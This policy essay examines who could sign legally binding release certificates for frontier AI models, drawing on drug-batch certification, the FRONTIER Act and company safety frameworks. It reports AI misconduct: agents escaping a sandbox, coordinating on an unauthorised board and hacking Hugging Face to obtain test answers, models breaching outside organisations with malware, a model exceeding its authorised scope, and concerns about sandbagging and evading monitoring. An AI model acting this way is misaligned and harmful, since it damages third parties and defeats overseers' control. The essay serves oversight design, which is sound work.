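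The case on novel weapons rested partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Other findings came from looking for a problem and not finding it. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and it had not found evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. An officer could truthfully sign that Anthropic had looked for such a jailbreak and not found one, but could not know that none existed.

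In tests without the added safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Someone had to weigh these results against each other and decide how far the added safeguards made up for the fewer refusals.

### Four sentences an officer could sign

The first candidate, an **evidence statement**, vouches for the safety report and leaves the reader to decide what follows from it:

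> To my knowledge, after the inquiries listed below, the attached report accurately describes every test result and safety incident that could materially affect the decision to release this model.

An omitted test, an undisclosed incident or a wrong description would make this sentence false, and an investigator could prove it from the company's records. The sentence can also be false without anyone being dishonest. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had listed the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section listed it as "very low". The card had also described a change to the grading of one test that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. A signer should not be penalized for mistakes like these, which is why the draft begins with "to my knowledge". The rule should also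 let the company correct an error promptly, as SB 1047's April draft did.

The evidence statement would do more for AI than for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug regulator sees trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, whereas many AI developers are reluctant to share information about their models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds a related gap in the annual audits that OpenAI proposes for federal law. The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its safety report was complete or whether it was too heavily redacted. Khan proposes that companies file a confidential unredacted version with a regulator. Combined with that filing, an officer's signature would give somebody inside the company a reason to ask what the report left out.

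An accurate report of an extremely dangerous model would still satisfy the evidence statement. A **framework statement** adds a check on what the company did about the evidence:

> The company completed every step that version [number] of its safety framework requires before the release of this model, except for the departures listed below.

Evidence that the company skipped a test or ignored a threshold would disprove a statement that it followed its framework. Much like the batch certificate, this statement requires the signer to compare what happened with a written document, but the company wrote this document and can rewrite it. The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a justification for any significant change to their framework, but only within 30 days after making it. A company could relax a threshold on Monday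 and release a model on Tuesday, and its officer could truthfully certify that it had followed the framework. The officer should therefore certify compliance with the version in force when the company began testing the model, and list every later change. The bill would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how far a company could lower its own standards.

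Precise-looking thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's framework has one that applies if the company observes AI doubling the pace of its research and development, or expects it to. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that METR estimated the actual speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate concerned an internal model newer than Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was then releasing. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. A day after the release, according to the same commentary, the company disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

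The two positions are compatible, because the decision on Mythos 5.2 concerned one model's effect and the filing concerned the company's overall progress. Anthropic's critic thinks the company should have treated the threshold as met anyway, since nobody could rule out a figure above two. An officer who had signed the framework statement on the day of release would have been relying on the more generous reading. A drafter can avoid some of these disputes by requiring the company to treat a threshold as crossed whenever it falls inside the confidence interval. Applied to the tablets, this rule would reject a batch whenever the laboratory's margin of error included a figure below the lower limit of 475 mg. The rule would sometimes hold back models that were actually below the threshold.

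A **standards statement** would replace the company's own document with somebody else's:

> [Accredited body] tested the safeguards listed below, in the configuration that the company is releasing, and they met [standard and edition].

A failed retest would cast serious doubt on this sentence, and a difference between the tested and released versions would make it false. In the earlier case, where the chief executive switched off a filter for large customers, the list of safeguards would have shown at once that those customers had received a version the head of safety never certified. Of the four sentences, this one is closest to a conformity check.

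The accredited bodies and the standard do not exist yet. Khan concludes that the evaluation methods and certified assessors that OpenAI's proposals depend on would take years to build. The FRONTIER Act would start by letting would-be verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, subject to approval by a Commerce Department official. Two verifiers could therefore use different tests for the same danger, and small differences between tests can matter a great deal. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that results can change with the order of the answer options or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended.

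A test for models also becomes less reliable once its questions appear in training data, because a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A standard would need secret tests that its owner replaced regularly, whereas a laboratory can use the same method to measure a tablet for decades.

The **risk statement** answers the question that most people would expect a release certificate to answer:

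> In my judgment, for the reasons given below, the expected benefits of releasing this model with the listed safeguards outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk.

The wording follows the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House text defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk covers foreseeable and material risks of contributing, in particular ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The text is fairly specific about what counts as a catastrophe but not about how much mitigation is acceptable.

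Suppose a company expects $20 billion of benefits from a model, and the catastrophe its staff fear would cost $1 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected loss if the chance of the catastrophe is below 2%. One expert estimates the chance at 0.1%, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, so the model passes. Another estimates 5%, which makes it $50 billion, so the model fails. The 3,000 clean tests cannot settle the disagreement, because the experts differ over attacks the testers did not try and over how much damage a successful attack would do.

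The same arithmetic permits more risk as the expected benefits grow. If the company expected $200 billion of benefits, a 19% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would pass. A regulator need not read the definition so mechanically, since it only requires the assessor to consider probability and magnitude. But the definition does not specify whose benefits count, how to compare money with deaths, or whether to compare releasing the model with having no model or with keeping the company's previous one. Future regulations could settle some of these points, but until then two officers could honestly sign opposite statements based on the same file and both comply.

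For medicines, a regulator weighs the benefits against the risks. An officer who signs the risk statement is therefore doing the regulator's job rather than the Qualified Person's, while working for the company that will profit from the release.

Later events can rarely prove the risk statement false. If the officer estimated a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and one happened, the estimate could still have been right, and several years without a catastrophe would not show that it was. An investigator could show that the officer did not hold the stated opinion, ignored a result in the company's own files, or reached a conclusion that no competent person could have drawn from the evidence. Showing any of these depends on a written record of the officer's reasons, so a signature without one would be almost useless.

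The officer could make the opinion easier to test by writing down, before the final evaluations, which results would lead to a refusal to sign. This would address one of thezvi's complaints about Anthropic's assessments. Thezvi accepts most of the company's conclusions but asks what result would have changed them on the biological and cyber thresholds. Refusal conditions are the closest a single company can come to a specification fixed in advance. They would not cover unexpected findings, but an officer who signed despite one would have to explain why.

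The FRONTIER Act separates fact from opinion for its outside verifiers, and a release certificate could do the same. The verifier's lead partner would certify that the assessment report was accurate and omitted nothing material. If the developer then promised improvements, the partner would sign a separate opinion, labelled as professional judgment, on whether they were adequate. An officer could likewise certify the evidence and framework statements as facts and give the risk statement as a reasoned opinion under its own heading. Leaving out the risk statement would make the post easier to fill, but a company could then release a model that its own accurate report showed to be dangerous, as long as its framework allowed it.

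### Could a risk judgment become a conformity check?

Qualified Persons also use judgment when they certify medicines, as with the drying step that ran twenty minutes too long, but they are judging one small change to a process that a regulator has already accepted.

The comparison therefore helps most with minor updates to a model, where an officer could certify that a change made no material difference to an already accepted assessment. It does not help with the first model in a series. Anthropic already presents its misalignment assessment as changes from the previous one, and thezvi, who likes the format, fears that it may lead people to keep relying on an old argument after it has stopped being credible. A rule allowing such certificates should require a new full assessment at fixed intervals.

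Structural engineers offer a better precedent, because they certify bridges and towers that nobody has built before, so uniqueness alone is no reason to refuse a signature. But an engineer can calculate how an untested design will behave, because the strength of steel and the weight of traffic follow well-understood rules, and building codes add a margin for error. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will be able to do. Models also face people who deliberately search for their weaknesses, a problem that wind and traffic do not pose.

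Engineers also face problems that their design codes don't cover. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under its first crowds in June 2000 that its operators closed it within days, and the codes of the time did not address how walkers adjust their steps to a moving deck. The profession judges such cases by asking whether the engineer used the skill and care that other engineers would have used at the time. The same test could apply to an officer's risk statement, but only once enough people do the job to allow a comparison.

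Some proponents of a signature accept that models have no specification today but argue that one could develop. The history of drug regulation supports this view. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the US Food and Drug Administration's review standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method, and how cancer researchers contributed much of the thinking on phased trials. They also say that the mismatch they find between drug approval and frontier AI is not proof of impossibility.

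This argument is fairly strong for safeguards. An inspector can check today whether a company has encrypted its model's weights, isolated its test environments or switched on its monitoring, without making a forecast. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which a standard for resistance to attack would need.

Dangerous capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's task suite could not produce a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench. METR also argues that no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because the evaluators would need deep access to its internal systems. A standard for these dangers would have to change faster than the models do, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

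A drafter can give a regulator the power to move items from the opinion part of the certificate to the factual part as standards become available. Encryption and monitoring could move almost immediately. The likelihood that a model would help someone build a novel weapon would stay in the opinion part for the foreseeable future, and the officer would have to give reasons for that opinion in each certificate.

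## Deciding which events need a signature

A certificate describes one version of a product at one moment, so a rule must specify when the certificate must be signed. This is easy for medicines because each batch stays in quarantine until the Qualified Person signs. Tablets age after release, but the regulator has already approved a shelf life, and no ingredients are added later.

Frontier model developers add to their models through changes such as further training and new tools. They can also open a model to new customers, switch off a safeguard, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the same reasoning model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. An early signature can prevent more harm than a late one, including harm inside the company, but the officer has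 less evidence to base it on.

### Before anyone outside has the model

The earliest event that could require a signature is the start of a large training run. Refusing to sign then would prevent any harm from the model, but the officer would have no model to test and would have to rely on the planned computing power, the training data and the results for earlier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to judge. The starting date is also uncertain, because runs fail and resume from saved copies, and developers often continue training a finished model with new methods.

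At this stage an officer can usefully sign only for the company's precautions. The officer could attest that the company stores the weights securely, tests intermediate versions at set intervals and always has someone on duty who can stop the run. These precautions change little from one run to the next, so a single certificate, renewed each quarter, could cover all the runs.

The next event is use inside the company, often with the model working as an agent that writes code and runs experiments on the company's systems. By then the developer can have a full set of capability tests. It can still prevent all misuse by outsiders, theft of the weights, sabotage of its safety work and attacks launched from its network. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts internal use as deployment and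 argues that internal models can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. Advocates of regulation quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) add that AI systems now do more of the development work themselves, while people find it harder to see why the systems act as they do.

Internal use also needs a starting point that a company cannot leave vague. One workable trigger is the first time staff give a model a task, or access to a live system, for any purpose other than testing the model.

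That trigger leaves out testing, where the most serious known incidents of 2026 began. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe how the agents escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke in to get the answers to their test. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

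OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records. It found that its models had broken into three outside organisations months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield report that nobody detected the breaches at the time. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the faulty tests back to April and reports that the malware ran on 15 systems.

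A certificate tied to public release would have covered neither case. One of the OpenAI models was already public, but a certificate for the public version would have described the product customers used, with its safeguards, not an agent inside a hacking test.

A rule that required a signature for "testing with internet access" would have missed both cases too, because neither company intended its models to have that access. The requirement should instead depend on the kind of test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Any test of that kind should need a certificate for the environment it runs in, whether or not that environment is meant to be online.

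The officer could not vouch for the model at this point, since the company runs the test to find out what the model can do. The certificate would instead cover containment. It would probably have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI, because staff can find an accidental connection in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. No checklist would have included a flaw that nobody knew about, so for OpenAI the useful conditions would have been live monitoring and a person with authority to stop the test. A monitor could have noticed the tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised board.

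### Limited access, general release and published weights

When a developer first gives outside customers access, it should have test results for the safeguards as well as for the model. It knows who the customers are, can watch what they do and can cut off one account without affecting the rest. It cannot undo an attack a customer has already carried out, but it can still prevent large-scale misuse.

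A model's release may be both "limited" and "general" on the same day, as OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 shows. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability, and it reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a rollout that began with selected organisations on 3 September and was to reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

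A certificate that named only Astra would have been ambiguous, because the risk depended on which customers had access to which functions. OpenAI also plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. These changes would alter the risk without altering the model's weights. The certificate should therefore identify the model, its safeguards and the group of users, and a change to any of the three should prompt a decision about whether a new signature is needed.

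By general release, the developer can add evidence from real customers, who try things that testers do not think of. It can still restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can no longer prevent the harm that occurs between the first successful misuse and its response. With hundreds of millions of users, a method of attack may spread within a few hours.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI made the decision one would hope a signer would make, and did so without a legal certificate. However, no law required an officer to record the reasons for the decision or the results that would justify reversing it. Shelving the public release also left open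 whether staff should keep using the model internally, where acting outside its authorised scope could also do damage. A signing rule should require the company to keep refusals on file with the certificates, so that a later signer has to explain what changed.

ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, an officer could meet every condition in a certificate and still not know whether the developer could release the model.

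Publishing the weights needs a separate signature because the developer cannot take them back or prevent misuse of the copies, though it can warn people and help them defend themselves. The evidence for a hosted model does not apply to published weights, since it usually depends on filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. The officer would need tests of a copy that skilled people had retrained to remove its refusals.

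### How the FRONTIER Act draws the lines

A drafter could reuse definitions from the FRONTIER Act, although its sponsors are rewriting the bill. They had not released the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so providing it to one customer is enough. The definition excludes access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model.

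The exclusion is reasonable for METR, but a company could stretch it by calling its first customers testers. The people with full access to Astra's cyber functions might or might not count as testers, depending on whether they mainly examined the model or used it to defend their own networks. A signing rule could settle such cases by treating any use in a third party's ordinary work as deployment.

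Under the bill, a company's use of its own model never counts as deployment. The developer's framework must cover how it decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers must also send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Independent verifiers must assess those risks at the very largest developers at least every six months. None of these duties applies at the moment internal use begins. If a company filed its summary on 31 March and began using a much more capable model internally on 1 April, its next summary would not be due until the end of June.

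A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights and adding a feature. The phrase "how such model is deployed" describes a new tool or a removed filter well but describes further training poorly, because the company may offer the retrained model to the same customers in the same way.

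The definition is also circular, because a change counts only if it requires an assessment, and the developer decides that by a process described in its own framework. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria. But Trahan's office (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as narrow, so the criteria might not be able to cover changes that the statute leaves out. Any amendment should write further training and the removal of a safeguard into the definition itself.

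Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by 3%, each may look insignificant, but together they raise it by 34%. The rule should compare each update with the last version that received a full assessment, not with the version before it.

The bill would have done more about the July incidents than its definition of deployment suggests. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for testing, so OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the intrusion. Anthropic's 72 hours would have started only when it learned of the breaches, months after they happened. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might not have covered the Hugging Face case, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and to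 incidents outside "structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast points out.

### One model, three signatures

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. Staff test it for two weeks in an environment that already has a containment certificate. An officer then signs three times, and each signature permits only what its conditions describe.

| Signature | Evidence due | Conditions | What suspends it |
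|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 15 March | Capability tests with safeguards off; a check of every system the agents can reach | 300 named staff; no agent access to security or monitoring systems; daily review of logs | An agent acts outside its task on a live system; a day's logs are missing |
| Limited access, 26 April | Six weeks of internal incident records; an outside evaluator's report; attack tests on the exact version customers will get | 40 vetted organisations; access only through the company's servers; a cut-off for each account | More than 0.5% of detected attack requests succeed; a customer passes on its access; the company loosens a listed safeguard |
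| General release, 14 June | Seven weeks of customer data; repeat attack tests; a rehearsal of moving users back to the previous model | Advanced cyber functions stay with the vetted organisations; weights stay private; the previous model stays ready | Staff cannot block a working jailbreak within 24 hours; the evaluator withdraws a finding |

In May the company's reviewers find 2,000 attack requests in the customer logs, of which 14 succeeded, or 0.7%. The engineers point out that this could be bad luck, since a true rate of exactly 0.5% would produce 14 or more successes about one time in seven. The certificate is suspended anyway, because the condition refers to the observed rate. The true rate may well be higher, since the attacks that reviewers miss are likely to include successful ones.

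The company adds a stricter filter and runs 3,000 new attack tests. Six succeed, a rate of 0.2%, with the upper end of the 95% confidence range at about 0.4%. The officer restores limited access on 7 June and postpones general release to 28 June to collect three weeks of customer data with the new filter. If the only signature had come at general release, no signed condition would have applied in May, and the company could have kept the customers connected while its engineers debated.

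In August the company wants the model to log in to users' accounts and make purchases. This is a new ability to act, so it needs a new signature, with tests of how the model responds to instructions on a malicious web page. In the same week, staff tighten a filter after a customer's complaint. That change should take effect at once, with a note in the file, because waiting for a signature would leave a known weakness unfixed.

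### Withdrawing a certificate

A developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, while a drug company recalling a batch has to find the tablets. But hospitals, banks and software companies may already have built the model into their work, and an officer whose only options are to leave it on or shut it down for everyone will hesitate. The timetable therefore has the developer keep the previous model ready, and it lists withdrawal conditions for each function and group of users. If someone publishes a jailbreak for the cyber functions, for example, the developer can withdraw those functions and leave the rest running.

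The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to government orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. Each order would have to include the criteria for lifting it. Orders would cover modified versions of the model unless they specified otherwise, so a company could not avoid one by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

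A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. ARI's emergency orders, by contrast, would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend them, although they could include recalling a deployed model. ARI also wants developers to write stopping conditions into their frameworks in advance, and to halt whenever there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. With such conditions in place, the government would rarely need its emergency power. A release certificate could likewise require that if the officer and the outside evaluator disagreed about a safeguard, the function it protected would stay off until they agreed.

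Withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing the problem. The Anthropic breaches would not have suspended any certificate in April, because nobody knew about them then. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a verifier to report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. A certificate should also expire, perhaps six months after signing, unless somebody has looked at the evidence again.

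### Keeping the number of signatures manageable

Anthropic announced three models in September 2026. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Reuters reported Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and ASCII.jp reported Claude Sonnet 5.5 before the end of the month. At three signatures per model, a company that kept up this pace would need nine a month. If an officer spent 40 hours on the evidence for each signature, that would take 360 hours, more than two months of full-time work, before counting any modifications. A Qualified Person checks batch after batch against the same specification, but an officer making nine risk judgments a month would soon be signing summaries that other people wrote.

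One alternative is to certify the company at regular intervals. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October but has not introduced as a bill, would have executives sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would therefore certify four times a year, however many models the company launched. The framework would also require federal approval before any high-risk system is released, including those launched between certifications.

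Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly for regulating the company instead of each model. Their rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. A developer could then not avoid the rules by keeping a model just under a training-compute threshold, and the rules would cover work not tied to a particular model, such as guarding against insiders who sabotage safety systems. Their argument is strong for training and testing, where the officer would be vouching for precautions that all the company's models share. It is weaker for general release or published weights, where the danger depends heavily on the particular model and its safeguards.

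A rule could reduce the number of signatures considerably by treating these events differently. Quarterly certificates would cover training runs and test environments. Internal use, limited access, general release, publication of weights and any loosening of a listed safeguard would each need a separate signature. A model that scored lower than an already certified one on every dangerous-capability test, and had the same tools and safeguards, could go straight to general release with one signature. If two of three new models qualified, the three would need five signatures instead of nine. The exemption would require a check that the model had not recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

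## Deciding who could be qualified to sign

Even the reduced schedule of five signatures for three new models needs someone who can read the evidence behind each signature and spot any flaws in it. Medicines law describes that person in detail, but no law does so for frontier models. The closest equivalent is whoever has the final say over a release under the developer's own safety framework, and some frameworks make that person hard to identify.

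### Who has the final say now

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result.

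They send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Normally neither body has to agree, but both must approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The report appears every three to six months, so one decision can cover several models.

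OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, approves or rejects the recommendation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group can approve a deployment or ask for more tests or stronger protections. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it gave the committee authority to delay a launch.

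OpenAI has since added more reviews. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before outsiders get it. The company writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August the company was preparing a new version, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

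When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could learn little about who made the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a statement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented the decision as the company's, and Jain may have made it, recommended it or only explained it.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the safety case, a written argument that the model was safe enough. It gave three internal councils as examples. Google has since revised the framework, so a drafter should check the councils' current names. The drafter should also ask which council member makes the final decision.

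METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found accountability provisions in the published policies of all twelve developers it compared. But METR counted any intention to set up internal or external oversight, so a company can be included without having made a particular person responsible.

### Four tests for a signer

A signer first needs enough technical understanding to challenge the evidence. For example, an officer who receives METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol should ask, without being prompted, how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

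The signer also needs access to all the evidence. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, without access to its weights or training data, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a signer who sees only finished summaries could miss a serious problem.

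The third test is whether the signer can stop the release. A refusal must block the launch, and the company must not be able to override it by appointing someone more willing to sign.

Finally, the signer should not be rewarded for approving a release. Salary is easier to separate from that decision than equity is. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity. A signer who holds $2 million in shares and expects a postponed launch to cut their price by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 by refusing to sign.

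The table scores six candidates on these tests as of today. A score of 2 means the candidate would usually pass, 1 means it depends on the person or company, and 0 means the candidate would usually fail. The scores are rough judgments, and adding them up would be a mistake because a signer who fails one test badly cannot make up for it on another.

| Candidate | Understanding | Access | Power to stop | No reward for yes | What a statute could improve |
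|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Very little |
| Chief technology officer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Power |
| Designated safety officer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Power, pay and job security |
| Board member | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Access |
| Outside licensed professional | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Access and power |
| Panel, each member signing for one field | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Power, pay and job security |

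The chief executive can stop a release but usually has more to gain from it than anyone else in the company. A chief executive's signature would therefore be useful only alongside someone else's, much as Sarbanes-Oxley pairs the officers' certificate with an outside audit. In the earlier example of the switched-off filter, a signed promise to launch only the certified version would have made the chief executive answerable for the change.

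California's SB 1047 named the chief technology officer as the signer. That officer usually understands how the company trained the model, but often led the project too, and would be judging their own staff's work.

A designated safety officer is a better choice, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has many of the necessary duties. The officer approves relevant deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and checks whether the work has enough resources. The officer also receives staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, while reports about the officer's own conduct go to at least one board member. The main weakness is the officer's financial stake. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore a founder's refusal to sign, but a founder's shares also make refusing very expensive. A rule could put the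 signer's shares in a blind trust, or fix their value before the evaluations begin.

A safety officer also depends on a team that management can reorganise. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, the signer should have to approve in writing any large cut to the staff who produce the evidence. Otherwise an officer could lose the people needed for an informed signature and still have to sign.

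Board members without shares have the least to gain financially from a release, but most directors lack the expertise to challenge a cyber evaluation, and they rely on management for information. Some do have the expertise, such as Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when it became independent. Directors also normally act as a board, so one director's refusal to sign would not stop a launch unless the law or the company's rules gave it that effect.

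An outside professional is the weakest candidate to sign today because no law requires a developer to get an outside signature before a launch. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would improve access by requiring the largest developers to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted documents, staff and systems on request. The verifier would have to disclose any material limits in its report. For the separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its framework, the bill would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and would bar the developer from making the fee depend on the result. These rules would not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again the following year.

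Anthropic's criteria for its own outside reviewers exclude any team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers and anyone above them in their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

The FRONTIER Act would make outside verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The verifier could still lose its licence, but a drafter who wants outside signers to be personally liable would have to change this clause.

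A legislature can give a signer access and power in a few sentences, and it can restrict their pay and shares, but it cannot make them understand what they are signing. The panel therefore deserves serious attention, despite the problems that come with several signatures.

### What makes a Qualified Person's competence testable

Article 49 of the medicines directive requires a degree, normally lasting at least four years, that covers twelve subjects, including analytical chemistry, microbiology, toxicology and pharmaceutical technology. Candidates must then spend at least two years analysing and testing medicines, though a longer degree can shorten this period. In Britain, which kept the post after leaving the EU, three professional bodies jointly assess candidates, partly by interview.

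These requirements work because experts mostly agree on how to do the job, so an examiner can ask how to measure an active ingredient or investigate a failed test and judge the answer.

The signer of a model release would need to understand at least four fields. They would need biology and chemistry to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and cyber security to judge whether it could break into well-defended systems. They would need machine learning to judge whether the testers got the model's best performance and whether the safeguards would survive further training. They would also need to know how to assess behaviour, to find out whether a model recognises tests, deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Few people are expert in two of these fields, and probably no one is expert in all four.

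The behavioural field is also the least settled. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up too easily at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. An examiner could check whether a candidate understands this trade-off, but could not mark an answer about exactly how much overreach is acceptable, because the profession has not agreed on a limit.

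No established examination or professional register covers release signers. The closest proposals deal with auditors and verifiers, and they mostly ask for a description of competence without testing it. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. Enrolment would identify auditors and record complaints against them, but it would not measure their competence. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, from the same year, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Those bodies would have set most of the technical standards. The legislative session for both bills has ended, so a drafter should check what became of each before borrowing from it.

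The FRONTIER Act would require organisations applying for a verifier's licence to document the technical qualifications of their staff and any subcontractors, but it does not specify a required degree, length of experience or examination. The Commerce Department official who grants the licence could consult expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, and these panels might eventually develop a common standard. The lead partner who signs each assessment report would also certify that the verifier was qualified to carry it out. This is a weak check, since an organisation that lacks expertise in a field may not recognise what it is missing.

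The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives examples of suitable experience for model evaluators: a doctorate or equivalent research, work on a widely used evaluation method, or about three years in a relevant field. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has separate sections for qualified evaluation teams and for allocating responsibility for risk. A drafter could turn these ideas into requirements for a signer by adding supervised practice and an examination.

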